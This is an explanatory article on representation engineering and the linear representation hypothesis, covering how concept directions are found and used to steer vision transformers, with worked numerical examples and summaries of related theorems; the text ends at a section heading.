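# Linear representations in vision transformers and steering beyond language models

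## Vision transformers, concept directions and steering

Representation engineering is a set of techniques for finding concepts in a neural network's internal activity and changing that activity to alter the network's behavior. Researchers developed it mainly on large language models, where adding a single vector to the network's activity while it runs can make a chatbot refuse more or fewer requests. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal activity. This explanation isn't specific to language, and *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi et al., 2025) cites support for it from both image and text models. If the hypothesis holds for image models, the same techniques should work on them. Vision transformers are a natural place to check because they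 have almost the same design as language models.

### From pixels to a running vector

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) and kept it as close as they could to the transformer already used for text.

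A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can be divided into a grid of 14 rows and 14 columns, giving 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch is a list of 768 numbers (256 pixels with three colour values each). The network multiplies each list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for that patch's place in the sequence. The sum is called a patch token. Before training, the position embeddings contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn the layout of images from data.

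The model adds an extra vector, called the class token, to the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no part of the image and starts out the same for every image. It gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers. Its final state summarizes the whole image, and a small classifier uses it to compute a label.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for every token it computes a weighted mix of information from all positions, so that even in the first layer a patch in one corner can affect a patch in the opposite corner. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of two layers, then processes each token on its own. Neither part replaces the vector that it works on. Each computes an update, and the network adds the update to what was already there. Leaving out a rescaling step before each part, one layer turns a token's vector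 h into h″ like this:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds two updates to a token's vector, so after ten layers the vector is its starting value plus twenty updates. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 6 joins the sum in the same way as the network's own updates, and every later layer works on the new total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so a concept's direction may run at any angle to them, and a search for one neuron per concept can easily miss it.

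A vision transformer has one such running vector for every token, so anyone steering it must decide whether to change the vectors for the class token, all the patch tokens, or only the patches that cover a particular object. The number of layers to choose from and the length of the vectors depend on the model's size. Base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, Large has 24 and 1,024, and Huge has 32 and 1,280. A name such as ViT-B/32 gives the size (Base) and the width of a patch in pixels (32).

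### How image encoders learn

The architecture does not determine how the network is trained. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used supervised training, in which every image comes with a class label that the network learns to predict. When trained on the 1.3 million images of the standard ImageNet collection, their models were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks, the older design that slides small filters across an image. After training on 303 million images in 18,000 classes, their largest model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet.

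CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder on captioned images. Training raises the similarity between each image's vector and its caption's vector, and lowers the similarity between mismatched pairs. SigLIP, from Google, also uses two encoders but judges whether each image and caption match independently of the other pairs, whereas CLIP scores each caption relative to the others in the batch. Because images and text share one space, a user can classify an image by finding which of several written descriptions is closest to it.

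Other encoders learn from images alone. DINO, from Meta, runs two copies of a network on different crops of the same image and trains one copy, the student, to match the output of the other, the teacher. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. A masked autoencoder hides most of an image's patches, typically three quarters, and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels from the rest. Neither method uses labels or text, so if one of these networks has a direction for a human concept, it learned that direction from the images.

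An image encoder outputs vectors rather than text or images. Steering one can change a label score, the match between an image and a caption, or the behaviour of a larger system that takes those vectors as input.

### Reading and control

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the field in *Representation Engineering* and divided the work into reading and control. Reading means finding the direction that represents a concept. For honesty, for example, they give a language model inputs that differ in how honest they are, record the activations at a chosen layer and token (by default the last token of the text), and fit a linear model to them. They usually use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and apply it to the differences between paired activations. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. The dot product of a new activation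 with the resulting vector then gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

Control means adding that vector to the activations, subtracting it, or removing the part of the activations that lies along it. Zou and colleagues found a stronger variant, in which they run the same input under two opposed instructions and use the difference between the two activations as the vector. This makes the change specific to each input. An image encoder takes no instructions, so the nearest equivalent would be to compare two versions of one picture that differ only in the concept.

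A vector that predicts a concept on new inputs shows only that the two are correlated. If adding the vector to the network's activations changes the output as expected, the direction has a causal effect. Removing it and measuring the loss in performance tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it afterwards tests whether it is sufficient. Zou and colleagues warn that a direction that works well for reading a concept may fail for controlling it.

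The approach has worked well on language models. Zou and colleagues raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers. Representation engineering controlled the target concept better than prompting in about three quarters of the comparisons, but most of those comparisons come from papers that propose such methods, which biases the count in their favor. In AxBench, a thorough benchmark, prompting worked better for concrete topics.

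Zou and colleagues also ran one small experiment on a vision transformer, CLIP ViT-B/32. They used 512 pictures of a cartoon character to look for the direction from a neutral face to each of six emotions, but did not try to steer the model. On 128 further pictures, the directions detected happiness with 74.2% accuracy, anger with 72.7% and disgust with only 60.9%. If the task was to tell each emotion from a neutral face, guessing would give about 50%. The figures also come from whichever of the 12 layers did best, which biases them upward.

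### The steering formulas

A popular and simpler way to find a direction is the difference in means. Record activations for inputs that have the concept and for inputs that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without the concept)

Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal in language models in this way, as Barez and colleagues recount. They subtracted the average activation on prompts that the model answers from the average on prompts that it refuses. To steer, add the vector at a strength α, which may be negative:

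h′ = h + αv

To project the direction out, subtract the part of the activation that lies along it. Here h · v is the dot product (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results) and ‖v‖² is the dot product of v with itself:

h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

Suppose activations have three numbers instead of 768 and the concept is glasses on a face. Two faces with glasses give (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 2), which average to (3, 2, 2). Two faces without them give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), which average to (1, 2, 1). The difference in means is v = (2, 0, 1), and ‖v‖² = 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. A new face has activation (1, 4, 3).

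| Activation | Vector | Score (dot product with v) |
|---|---|---|
| Average face with glasses | (3, 2, 2) | 8 |
| Average face without glasses | (1, 2, 1) | 3 |
| New face, unchanged | (1, 4, 3) | 5 |
| New face, v added at α = 1 | (3, 4, 4) | 10 |
| New face, v added at α = 2 | (5, 4, 5) | 15 |
| New face, v projected out | (−1, 4, 2) | 0 |

Each unit of α raises the score by ‖v‖² = 5, the gap between the two average scores. A strength of 1 therefore moves an activation by the typical difference between having the concept and lacking it. At α = 2 the new face scores 15, while the two real faces with glasses score 10 and 6. The later layers now receive an activation unlike any in the sample, and their response is hard to predict.

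Projecting out the direction sets the score to 0, but the faces without glasses score 2 and 4. The resulting activation is therefore not that of a face without glasses, and it too may lie outside the range that the network normally works in. Imitating a face without glasses would require moving the score to about 3.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of an image from the network's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Only the probe is trained, on labelled examples, while the network stays frozen. High accuracy on new images means that a flat boundary in activation space separates images with the property from those without it, but does not show that the network uses the property. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe may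 detect something merely correlated with its target, and that later layers may never use the information. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A probe's weights form a vector that can replace v in the formulas above. This vector may not match the difference in means, because the weights that best separate two groups depend on each group's spread as well as its mean.

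Sparse autoencoders need no labels. Such a network has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of dictionary vectors, each multiplied by its number in the list. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, the z's are the numbers in the list, and λ sets how heavily training penalises non-zero entries. If all goes well, each dictionary entry, or feature, corresponds to one recognisable thing. Someone still has to find out what, usually by looking at the images on which the feature is strongest. Adding a feature's dictionary vector to the activation then steers the network, exactly as with v. Sparse autoencoders offer thousands of candidate directions that nobody had to think of in advance, but they assume from the start that activations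 are sums of directions. According to Barez and colleagues, many of the features that they extract may have no causal role or be illusory.

### Concept directions before language-model steering

Arithmetic on concepts became well known through word vectors, lists of numbers that a network learns for each word from the words around it. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described the famous example: the vector for "King", minus "Man", plus "Woman", is closest to "Queen". They tested the idea on 8,869 questions about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and 10,675 about grammar. Among the designs they trained on the same text, the best on meaning correctly answered 55% of those questions and 59% of the grammar questions. The test was strict in counting synonyms as errors, but lenient in excluding the question's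 own words from the search for the nearest word.

Two years later, the same arithmetic worked on faces. Radford and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied image generators that turn a list of random numbers into a picture. Each generator is trained against a second network that learns to tell its pictures from real ones. The researchers added and subtracted the lists that had produced certain faces. As the tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes it, a man with glasses, minus a man without, plus a woman without, gave a woman with glasses. Results from single faces were unstable, and became reliable only when the researchers averaged the lists for three examples of each kind. They also built a "turn" vector from faces looking left and faces looking right, and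 adding it in varying amounts rotated other faces.

The face experiments changed only the generator's input vectors, but another experiment in the same paper changed its internal activations. The team drew boxes by hand around 52 windows in 150 generated bedroom images, then trained a linear classifier to predict from a late layer's activations whether a spot lay on a window. They switched off all 200 channels that had positive weights in the classifier. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and replaced them with doors or mirrors, with some loss of image quality. In later terms, the team used a linear probe to read a concept from the activations, then changed those activations to control the output.

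Work on image editing came even closer to the difference in means. According to Wehner and colleagues, Upchurch and colleagues (2017) changed an attribute of a photograph by moving its features inside a convolutional network along the line between images with the attribute and images without it.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied concept directions to image classifiers. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures; as few as 30 may be enough. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector. The method then uses a derivative to calculate how a tiny push along that vector would change the score for a class, such as zebra, and reports the share of zebra pictures whose score would rise. Random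 pictures also yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with new random sets, and kept only concepts whose results were consistent. They found that stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines. Because the derivative is taken at the unchanged activation, the result does not show what a push of ordinary size would do.

Zou and colleagues note that earlier work on locating and editing concepts dealt mainly with vision models. However, the image networks in these experiments were convolutional; the vision transformer did not appear until 2020.

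## What the hypothesis claims and what steering needs from it

The linear representation hypothesis, as usually stated, leaves open how many concepts have directions and what makes something a direction. Researchers have filled these gaps differently, and they often cite evidence for one reading in support of another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current use of the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues and counts 447 new papers using it in 2025.

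### Strong and weak versions

In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version holds that every feature a network uses is a direction, while the weak version holds only that some are. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, because finding many directions does not rule out other kinds of features.

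One clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, and researchers have found several. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Moving the activation along the circle predictably changed the models' answers in modular addition (counting that wraps around, as from Sunday to Monday). If the seven days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point about 154 degrees apart, so no single "next day" vector can work for both. A circle fits in a plane, though, so this example doesn't refute a broader hypothesis that lets a feature occupy several dimensions. Lee and colleagues also list a counterexample to the strong version from vision, handwritten digits in the last layer of DINOv2, a successor to the DINO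 encoder.

The weak version has the opposite problem, as Lee and colleagues point out, because it can't be refuted. If a concept turns out to have no direction, a defender can always reply that it wasn't one of the "some" that do. It is also no help to anyone who wants to steer a particular concept.

### Separable, directional and additive

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "linear" for a single concept. Let h₀ be the activation for an image without the concept, and h₁ the activation for the same image with only the concept added.

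Linear separability requires a weight vector w and a threshold c that put all the images on the correct side of a flat boundary:

w · h₁ > c and w · h₀ < c

Directional linearity requires every change to lie along the same vector v, by an amount α that may differ between images:

h₁ − h₀ = αv

Additive linearity also fixes the amount:

h₁ − h₀ = v

If every concept is additive, any activation is a starting point plus one vector per concept, so adding dirt and then darkness to a picture gives the same activation as adding them in the other order. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) states the hypothesis in nearly this form, as a weighted sum of feature vectors. Sparse autoencoders are built on the same assumption.

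Sonthalia and colleagues allow α to be any number, including a negative one. Steering works only if α is positive, because otherwise adding v would put dirt into some pictures and remove it from others.

Separability neither follows from the other two properties nor implies them. Suppose each activation is a single number. Clean kitchens are at 0 and dirty ones at 2, while clean carpets are at 3 and dirty ones at 5. Dirt always adds 2, so the concept is additive, yet no threshold puts 0 and 3 on one side and 2 and 5 on the other. A network with hundreds of dimensions can avoid this overlap by giving scene type its own direction. The reverse failure, where a boundary exists but the direction varies, matters more for steering.

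An exact linear readout of a concept is a stronger condition than linear separability. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) gives an example in which the activations 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. A threshold of 2.5 separates the labels perfectly, but no straight-line function of the activation outputs them exactly.

An accurate linear readout also does not show that the network arranges its activations simply. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) scrambled a pair of numbers with a fixed non-linear function and fed the result into a network with random weights. When the network was about 100 units wide, a linear regression on its activations recovered the original numbers almost perfectly, even though the network was untrained. In a wider random network, the activations formed a curved,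 saddle-shaped surface. With enough random features, almost any smooth quantity becomes linearly readable.

No trained network satisfies these equations exactly, so "approximately linear" needs a measure. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) shows that the parallelism score, a measure from theoretical neuroscience, equals 1 exactly when all of a concept's changes point the same way, and falls as they diverge. Even with a moderate score, steering can help very little. Suppose dirt moves one picture's activation by a distance of 1, and the steering vector also has length 1 but points 60 degrees away (a cosine of 0.5). The steered activation is then still at a distance of 1 from its target, as it was before steering. Halving the steering strength gives the best result, a distance of 0.87.

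### Why the vector that reads may not steer

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies three versions of the hypothesis in use. In the subspace version, the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king", for example, points the same way as the difference between those for "woman" and "man". In the measurement version, a linear probe can predict a concept. In the intervention version, adding a vector changes a concept without changing others.

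Park and colleagues proved how the three connect at the last step of a language model. At that step the model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

We can thus use the difference between the two word vectors to read gender from the text. If all such pairs differ in the same direction, one reading vector works for all of them.

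Steering changes λ instead. A steering vector for gender should have a positive dot product with gender's reading vector and a zero dot product with the reading vector of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as capitalisation. Suppose the reading vectors are (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for capitalisation. Adding (1, 0) to λ raises both log-odds by 1, so female text and capitalised text both become more likely. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds for gender by 1 and leaves those for capitalisation unchanged, so in this example gender should be steered with (1, −1) rather than with its reading vector.

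Park and colleagues convert one vector into the other with what they call a causal inner product, a way of multiplying vectors under which independently variable concepts are perpendicular. Measured this way, the two kinds of vector coincide. Several inner products meet the requirement, and the team had no principle for choosing among them. They used the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which gives

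steering vector = Cov(γ)⁻¹ × reading vector

For 26 of 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the concept's word pairs aligned with its direction more closely than random pairs did. The exception was the part-whole relation. Adding the gender vector at a strength of 0.2 made "queen" the most likely next word after "Long live the", and at 0.4 "king" was no longer in the top five.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the perpendicular directions appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and multiplying by the inverse covariance strengthens the effect. Perpendicularity is therefore weaker evidence that the model has learned which concepts are independent. The objection does not undermine the switch from "king" to "queen", but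 near-perpendicular random vectors might also explain why other concepts barely changed.

The proofs depend on the formula for word probabilities, so they cover only the last layer. Park and colleagues say they do not address earlier layers.

### What a testable claim has to name

Lee and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is well defined and testable only for a specific model, layer, feature and dataset, because changing any one of them can reverse the answer. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes identified stones as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but as "my stone" or "your stone" with 99% accuracy. GloVe, a set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

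Their proposed definition also separates forming a representation from using it. A feature is linearly represented if, for some matrix W and vector b, Wh + b predicts the feature with an average error no larger than a stated tolerance. The network uses the representation if a specified change to it produces the corresponding change in the output. For example, a claim about images might be that a linear classifier can use the class token after layer 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32 to tell dirty kitchens from clean ones, with at most 5% error on a named collection of photographs. One experiment could refute this claim, but it would not test whether the same holds for carpets.

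The definition makes claims precise, but its part about forming a representation requires only a linear readout, which Kutluozen and colleagues obtained from random weights. A steering claim must therefore rest on the part about how the representation is used. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the subspace, measurement and intervention versions of the hypothesis can be joined at any layer, since adding αv to an activation raises its score along v by α‖v‖². That equation holds for every vector, including a random one, and describes only the experimenter's score, so it doesn't show what the network does with the changed activation.

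Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They call the hypothesis a family of claims, which differ in which changes to a representation count as mere changes of description. (In mathematics, a group is a set of such changes that can be combined and undone.) Attention, for example, compares tokens through dot products between vectors called queries and keys. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the network computes the same function. More general transformations also preserve these dot products while changing the angles between keys, so those angles are not a property of the function the network computes.

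The same reasoning separates probes from steering vectors. If a steering vector, computed as a difference in means, is (1, 1) and a probe has weights (1, 1), their cosine is 1. Changing the units of the activations so that the first number is ten times larger turns the steering vector into (10, 1), but the probe must become (0.1, 1) to keep giving the same readings. Their dot product is still 2, while their cosine falls to about 0.2. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on the choice of units. This is easy to miss because software stores both as lists of the same length. Lists from different layers also have the same length, but a direction found at layer 4 isn't necessarily meaningful at layer 9.

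Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network comes with one particular set of coordinates and that an engineer only needs to steer that network. In their view, though, a finding that depends on those coordinates describes one trained network, and researchers who want to generalise from it must show that it recurs when the network is trained again.

### The steering claim and its premises

Representation engineering holds promise beyond language because steering should work in any network that represents concepts approximately linearly. Bartoszcze and colleagues treat this linearity as the foundation of the field. They argue that if properties such as sentiment or style did not occupy approximately linear subspaces, adding and projecting out vectors would not work, and changing one property might unpredictably alter others. Their supporting evidence comes mostly from language models. The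 vision study they cite as support, by Bau and colleagues, found directions for recognisable objects in convolutional networks, so it is not direct evidence about vision transformers.

Their argument makes linearity necessary for steering, while the promise requires it to be sufficient. To get from "approximately linear" to "steerable with one vector", four further things must hold:

- The concept has a direction.
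- The direction is the same across the inputs one wants to steer.
- Later layers use the direction.
- The shifted activation stays among those that later layers can handle.

Even randomly sorted pictures yield a vector, so obtaining one does not show that a concept has a direction. Park and colleagues used a better test. They averaged the differences of all the word pairs except one, checked whether the difference of the remaining pair pointed the same way, and repeated this for every pair. They used random pairs as the baseline. The test is harder to run on images because two photographs nearly always differ in more than one respect, whereas words come in ready-made pairs such as "king" and "queen".

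A direction can pass that test on one kind of picture and fail on another. Checking this requires estimating the direction from pictures of kitchens and comparing it with the change that dirt makes in pictures of carpets. In text, the word "dirty" connects the two cases, but images have no such shared token. Sonthalia and colleagues studied 46 image encoders and found a direction above chance within 99.1% of the groups of images they tested, but across only 52.2% of the pairs of groups.

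Only an intervention can show whether later layers use the direction. A random vector of equal length is a useful control, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the model's output.

The last condition is that the steered activation should still be one that a real image could produce. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe a related property, magnitude consistency, which means that inputs with similar meanings should produce activations of similar length. Adding a vector can break this property. If the vector is as long as the activation and perpendicular to it, the sum is 41% longer than the original activation. Some methods therefore rotate the activation and keep its length. Length is only a partial check, because an activation can have an ordinary length and still be one that no real image would produce.

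### Kitchens and carpets

A concept can be perfectly separable and still hard to steer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Images of clean kitchens have activations near (2, 0), and dirt moves them by (1, 0) to (3, 0). Images of clean carpets have activations near (0, 2), and dirt moves them in a different direction, by (0, 1) to (0, 3). The two coordinates add up to 2 for every clean image and 3 for every dirty one, so a single classifier with a threshold of 2.5 on the sum makes no mistakes in either group.

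To steer a clean carpet toward dirty, one could use the carpets' own vector, the kitchens' vector, or the difference in means computed from both groups together, which is (0.5, 0.5).

| Vector added to a clean carpet | New activation | Classifier's score | Distance from a dirty carpet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| Carpet vector (0, 1) | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Kitchen vector (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 3 | 1.41 |
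| Pooled vector (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 2.5) | 3 | 0.71 |

The classifier gives all three steered activations the same score and classifies each as dirty. But the kitchen vector has moved the carpet's activation further from the dirty carpets than it was at the start, to a region where the data contain neither carpets nor kitchens. Its length is now 2.24, between those of a clean carpet (2) and a dirty one (3), so a check on length would not have detected the problem.

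The effect of steering depends on the rest of the network. Suppose a later neuron detects dirty carpets by computing max(0, y − 2.5), where y is the second number, and another detects dirty kitchens in the same way from the first number. A real dirty carpet makes the carpet neuron respond with 0.5. Adding either the kitchen vector or the pooled vector leaves both neurons at zero. Doubling the pooled vector brings the carpet neuron to 0.5, but it puts the activation at (1, 3), a distance of 1 from any dirty carpet. Steering can therefore succeed with a direction that is only partly right, but the resulting activation may disrupt other neurons.

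### Why success at the last layer is weak evidence

If later layers simply added the two numbers, as the classifier does, all three vectors would have worked equally well. This is the normal situation at the end of a network. A vision transformer trained on labels computes its class scores by multiplying the final activation by a matrix U and adding a constant vector b. If an experimenter adds αv at that point, the scores become

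U(h + αv) + b = (Uh + b) + αUv

The shift αUv does not depend on the activation h, so each class score changes by the same amount for every image. This would be true whether the concept were represented along a direction, along a curve or at random. If u is the row of U for a given class, adding any vector that has a positive dot product with u raises that class's score, and about half of all random vectors meet this condition.

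A fixed shift in the scores does not change every label. If "cat" trails "dog" by 3 points on one image and by 1 on another, a vector that raises "cat" by 2 points relative to "dog" will change only the second label. Counting changed labels may therefore make the vector seem more effective on some images than on others, when the images only started at different distances from the decision boundary.

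The results at LLaMA-2's last step need the same care. The formula for word probabilities guarantees that adding any given vector to λ will shift the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by the same amount in every text. The evidence is that a direction found from other word pairs shifts these odds the right way and does not affect capitalisation, neither of which the formula guarantees. The equivalent evidence for an image encoder would be a vector, found from pictures without looking at U, that raises the intended class's score much more than random vectors do and does not affect unrelated classes.

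Steering at an earlier layer is a harder test because the attention and MLP layers that follow are not linear. For a small push, the output changes by roughly αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. J differs between images, so the same vector can raise a score for one image and lower it for another. The vector therefore passes a meaningful test if its effect is consistent across many varied images. Experiments on language models often find the strongest effects in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of traits such as truthfulness and refusal in which steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. The theory for the last layer does not explain this, and they list it as an open problem.

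Normalisation complicates the argument even at the end of the network. CLIP divides an image's vector by its length before comparing it with captions, and other vision transformers rescale the final activation before classifying it. Adding the vector before this step therefore doesn't shift the scores by a fixed amount. Suppose a caption has the vector (1, 0) and we add (3, 0) to two images. For an image at (3, 4), the similarity to the caption rises from 0.60 to 0.83. For an image at (0, 5), it rises from 0 to 0.51. The first image's similarity to an unrelated caption at (0, 1) also falls, from 0.80 to 0.55, although the added vector is perpendicular to that caption. As the strength grows, both normalised image vectors approach (1, 0) and lose the other information about the images.

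Part of the last-layer argument still holds after division by length. All captions compared with one image share the same divisor, so the same caption scores highest with or without normalisation. Normalisation still affects similarity values and searches that rank different images against one caption.

Because the network rescales activations, the effect of a given α depends on the layer. Yao and colleagues note that activations in the residual stream of language models grow longer with depth, so adding a vector of fixed length makes a smaller relative change in a late layer than in an early one. Some researchers also standardise the vector's length before multiplying it by α, while others do not. A strength of 2 in one experiment can therefore be a smaller relative change than a strength of 1 in another, and comparing them requires the length of the added vector relative to the activations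 at that layer.

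## Theoretical reasons to expect linear structure in image encoders

Steering with one vector works best when a concept moves the activation in the same direction for every image. Several theorems derive this kind of structure from how networks learn. Each depends on assumptions about the data or how well the network generalises, and most apply only to the end of the network.

### Contrastive training

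Suppose that an unknown function g generates each image x from a few hidden factors z, such as an object's position, size and colour, so that x = g(z). An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which a trained encoder f must recover z from x, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved such a theorem for contrastive learning, in which an encoder learns to tell related images, such as two crops of one photograph, from unrelated ones. They make four assumptions:

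- The factors of an image form a point on a sphere, and all points are equally likely.
- Related images have similar factors. If one image has factors z, the probability that its partner has factors z′ is proportional to exp(κ z · z′), where a larger κ means more similar pairs.
- Different factors always produce different images.
- The encoder is flexible enough to minimise the loss, and it sees an unlimited number of unrelated images.

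The loss is then lowest when the encoder judges correctly how likely any two images are to be a pair. It can express that judgement only through the dot product of its two output vectors, divided by a constant τ. At the minimum, therefore, every pair of images satisfies

f(x) · f(x′) / τ = κ z · z′

A map that preserves all dot products, up to a constant, also preserves all angles and relative distances. The only such maps from one sphere to another are rotations and reflections, combined with a change of scale. If the encoder transformed the factors in any other way, it would get some similarities wrong and the loss would rise.

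After a rotation, each factor is still exactly the dot product of the output with a fixed vector. However, one factor can't change alone on a sphere. Moving from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), for example, changes both numbers. The theorem therefore guarantees a linear readout but not additive linearity. Zimmermann and colleagues proved a second theorem for factors that fill a box or another convex region, using a loss that compares distances instead of dot products. This theorem does give additive linearity, so if size is a factor, a given increase in size adds the same vector to the output for every image. The sphere theorem is the closer match to CLIP, which compares normalised vectors, but it covers one encoder for pairs of images, whereas CLIP has separate encoders for images and captions.

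Zimmermann and colleagues accept that real data are unlikely to fit their assumptions exactly, but in their experiments the recovered factors stayed close to a linear function of the true ones even when the mismatch was severe. Their theorem unrealistically assumes that all factors vary equally between related images. Cropping a photograph, for example, changes the position of the animal in it but not its species. *InfoNCE* (Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to pairs of images in which some factors vary more than others, using a loss adapted to that case.

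### Training on labels

Supervised classification seems less likely to recover hidden factors, because the labels don't mention most of them. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that it can. In their model of the data, each class c has a centre v on the sphere of factors, and the images of that class scatter around it with a probability proportional to exp(κ v · z). If classes a and b are equally common, the true odds between them for an image with factors z are

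log [P(a) / P(b)] = κ (v_a − v_b) · z

A network that ends in a linear classifier computes the log-odds between classes a and b as β (w_a − w_b) · f(x), where the w's are the classifier's weight vectors and β is a learned scale. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is lowest when these log-odds equal the true ones. Each pair of classes therefore gives a linear equation relating f(x) to z. When the class centres are numerous and spread out enough, the only solution is for f(x) to be a fixed matrix times z.

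If species differ in typical size, a network that learns only to name animals would therefore have to encode size, because size shifts the odds between labels. It does not need to encode a factor that is the same for every class. Recovering d factors takes at least d + 1 classes, so a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes could recover at most 999 factors.

Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with 100 classes and 1,000 samples. With five factors, a linear map from the encoder's output explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. With twenty factors it explained 82.1%, and with five factors packed tightly around the class centres it explained 65.5%. The theorem applies at the exact minimum of the loss on unlimited data, so the linear fit after ordinary training can be well below perfect even when the data fit the assumptions.

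The true factors behind real photographs are unknown, so the test on ImageNet pictures used properties marked by human annotators instead. Linear classifiers predicted most of these properties from the second-to-last layer of a ViT-B/16 with better-than-chance accuracy. This is much weaker than the exact recovery in the theorem, and some properties, such as brightness, could also be predicted from untrained networks or raw pixels.

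Some factors don't fit the model. An object's orientation, for example, forms a closed loop because a full turn brings the object back to where it began. Reizinger and colleagues left such factors out of their tests on rendered images. A human concept also may not correspond to a factor. Dirt might mean stains on a carpet but unwashed plates in a kitchen. If these depend on different factors, neither theorem implies that they share a direction.

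### Recognising new combinations

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) starts from compositional generalisation, the ability to recognise familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations. Photographs often show a cat on a person and rarely a person on a cat, but a good encoder should let a simple classifier find the person in both. The paper works out what the encoder's output must look like if this always succeeds, without assuming anything about how images arise.

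In their setting the encoder is fixed. Gradient descent trains one linear classifier per concept on the encoder's output, using images of only some combinations. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination of concepts, some region of the output space exists in which the classifiers report that combination.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted subset of combinations are correct on all combinations.
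- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities to every image.

Transferability already implies divisibility, but the weaker requirement alone is enough to limit how many concepts an encoder can handle.

Their main proposition covers k concepts with two values each, such as clean or dirty, and two rules for which subsets of their combinations are permitted. The first rule permits every subset of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of them. The second permits subsets that consist of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. Ten concepts give 1,024 combinations, and the classifiers must learn from any 513 of them under the first rule or from 11 under the second.

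If an encoder meets all three requirements under either rule, its output for an image with concept values c₁, …, c_k is a sum of one vector per concept:

z = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k)

The vectors by which different concepts change the output are also perpendicular, so for any two concepts i and j

[u_i(1) − u_i(0)] · [u_j(1) − u_j(0)] = 0

The first equation is additive linearity. Uselis and colleagues also proved the converse, that any encoder with this structure meets the requirements.

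### Why four images must form a rectangle

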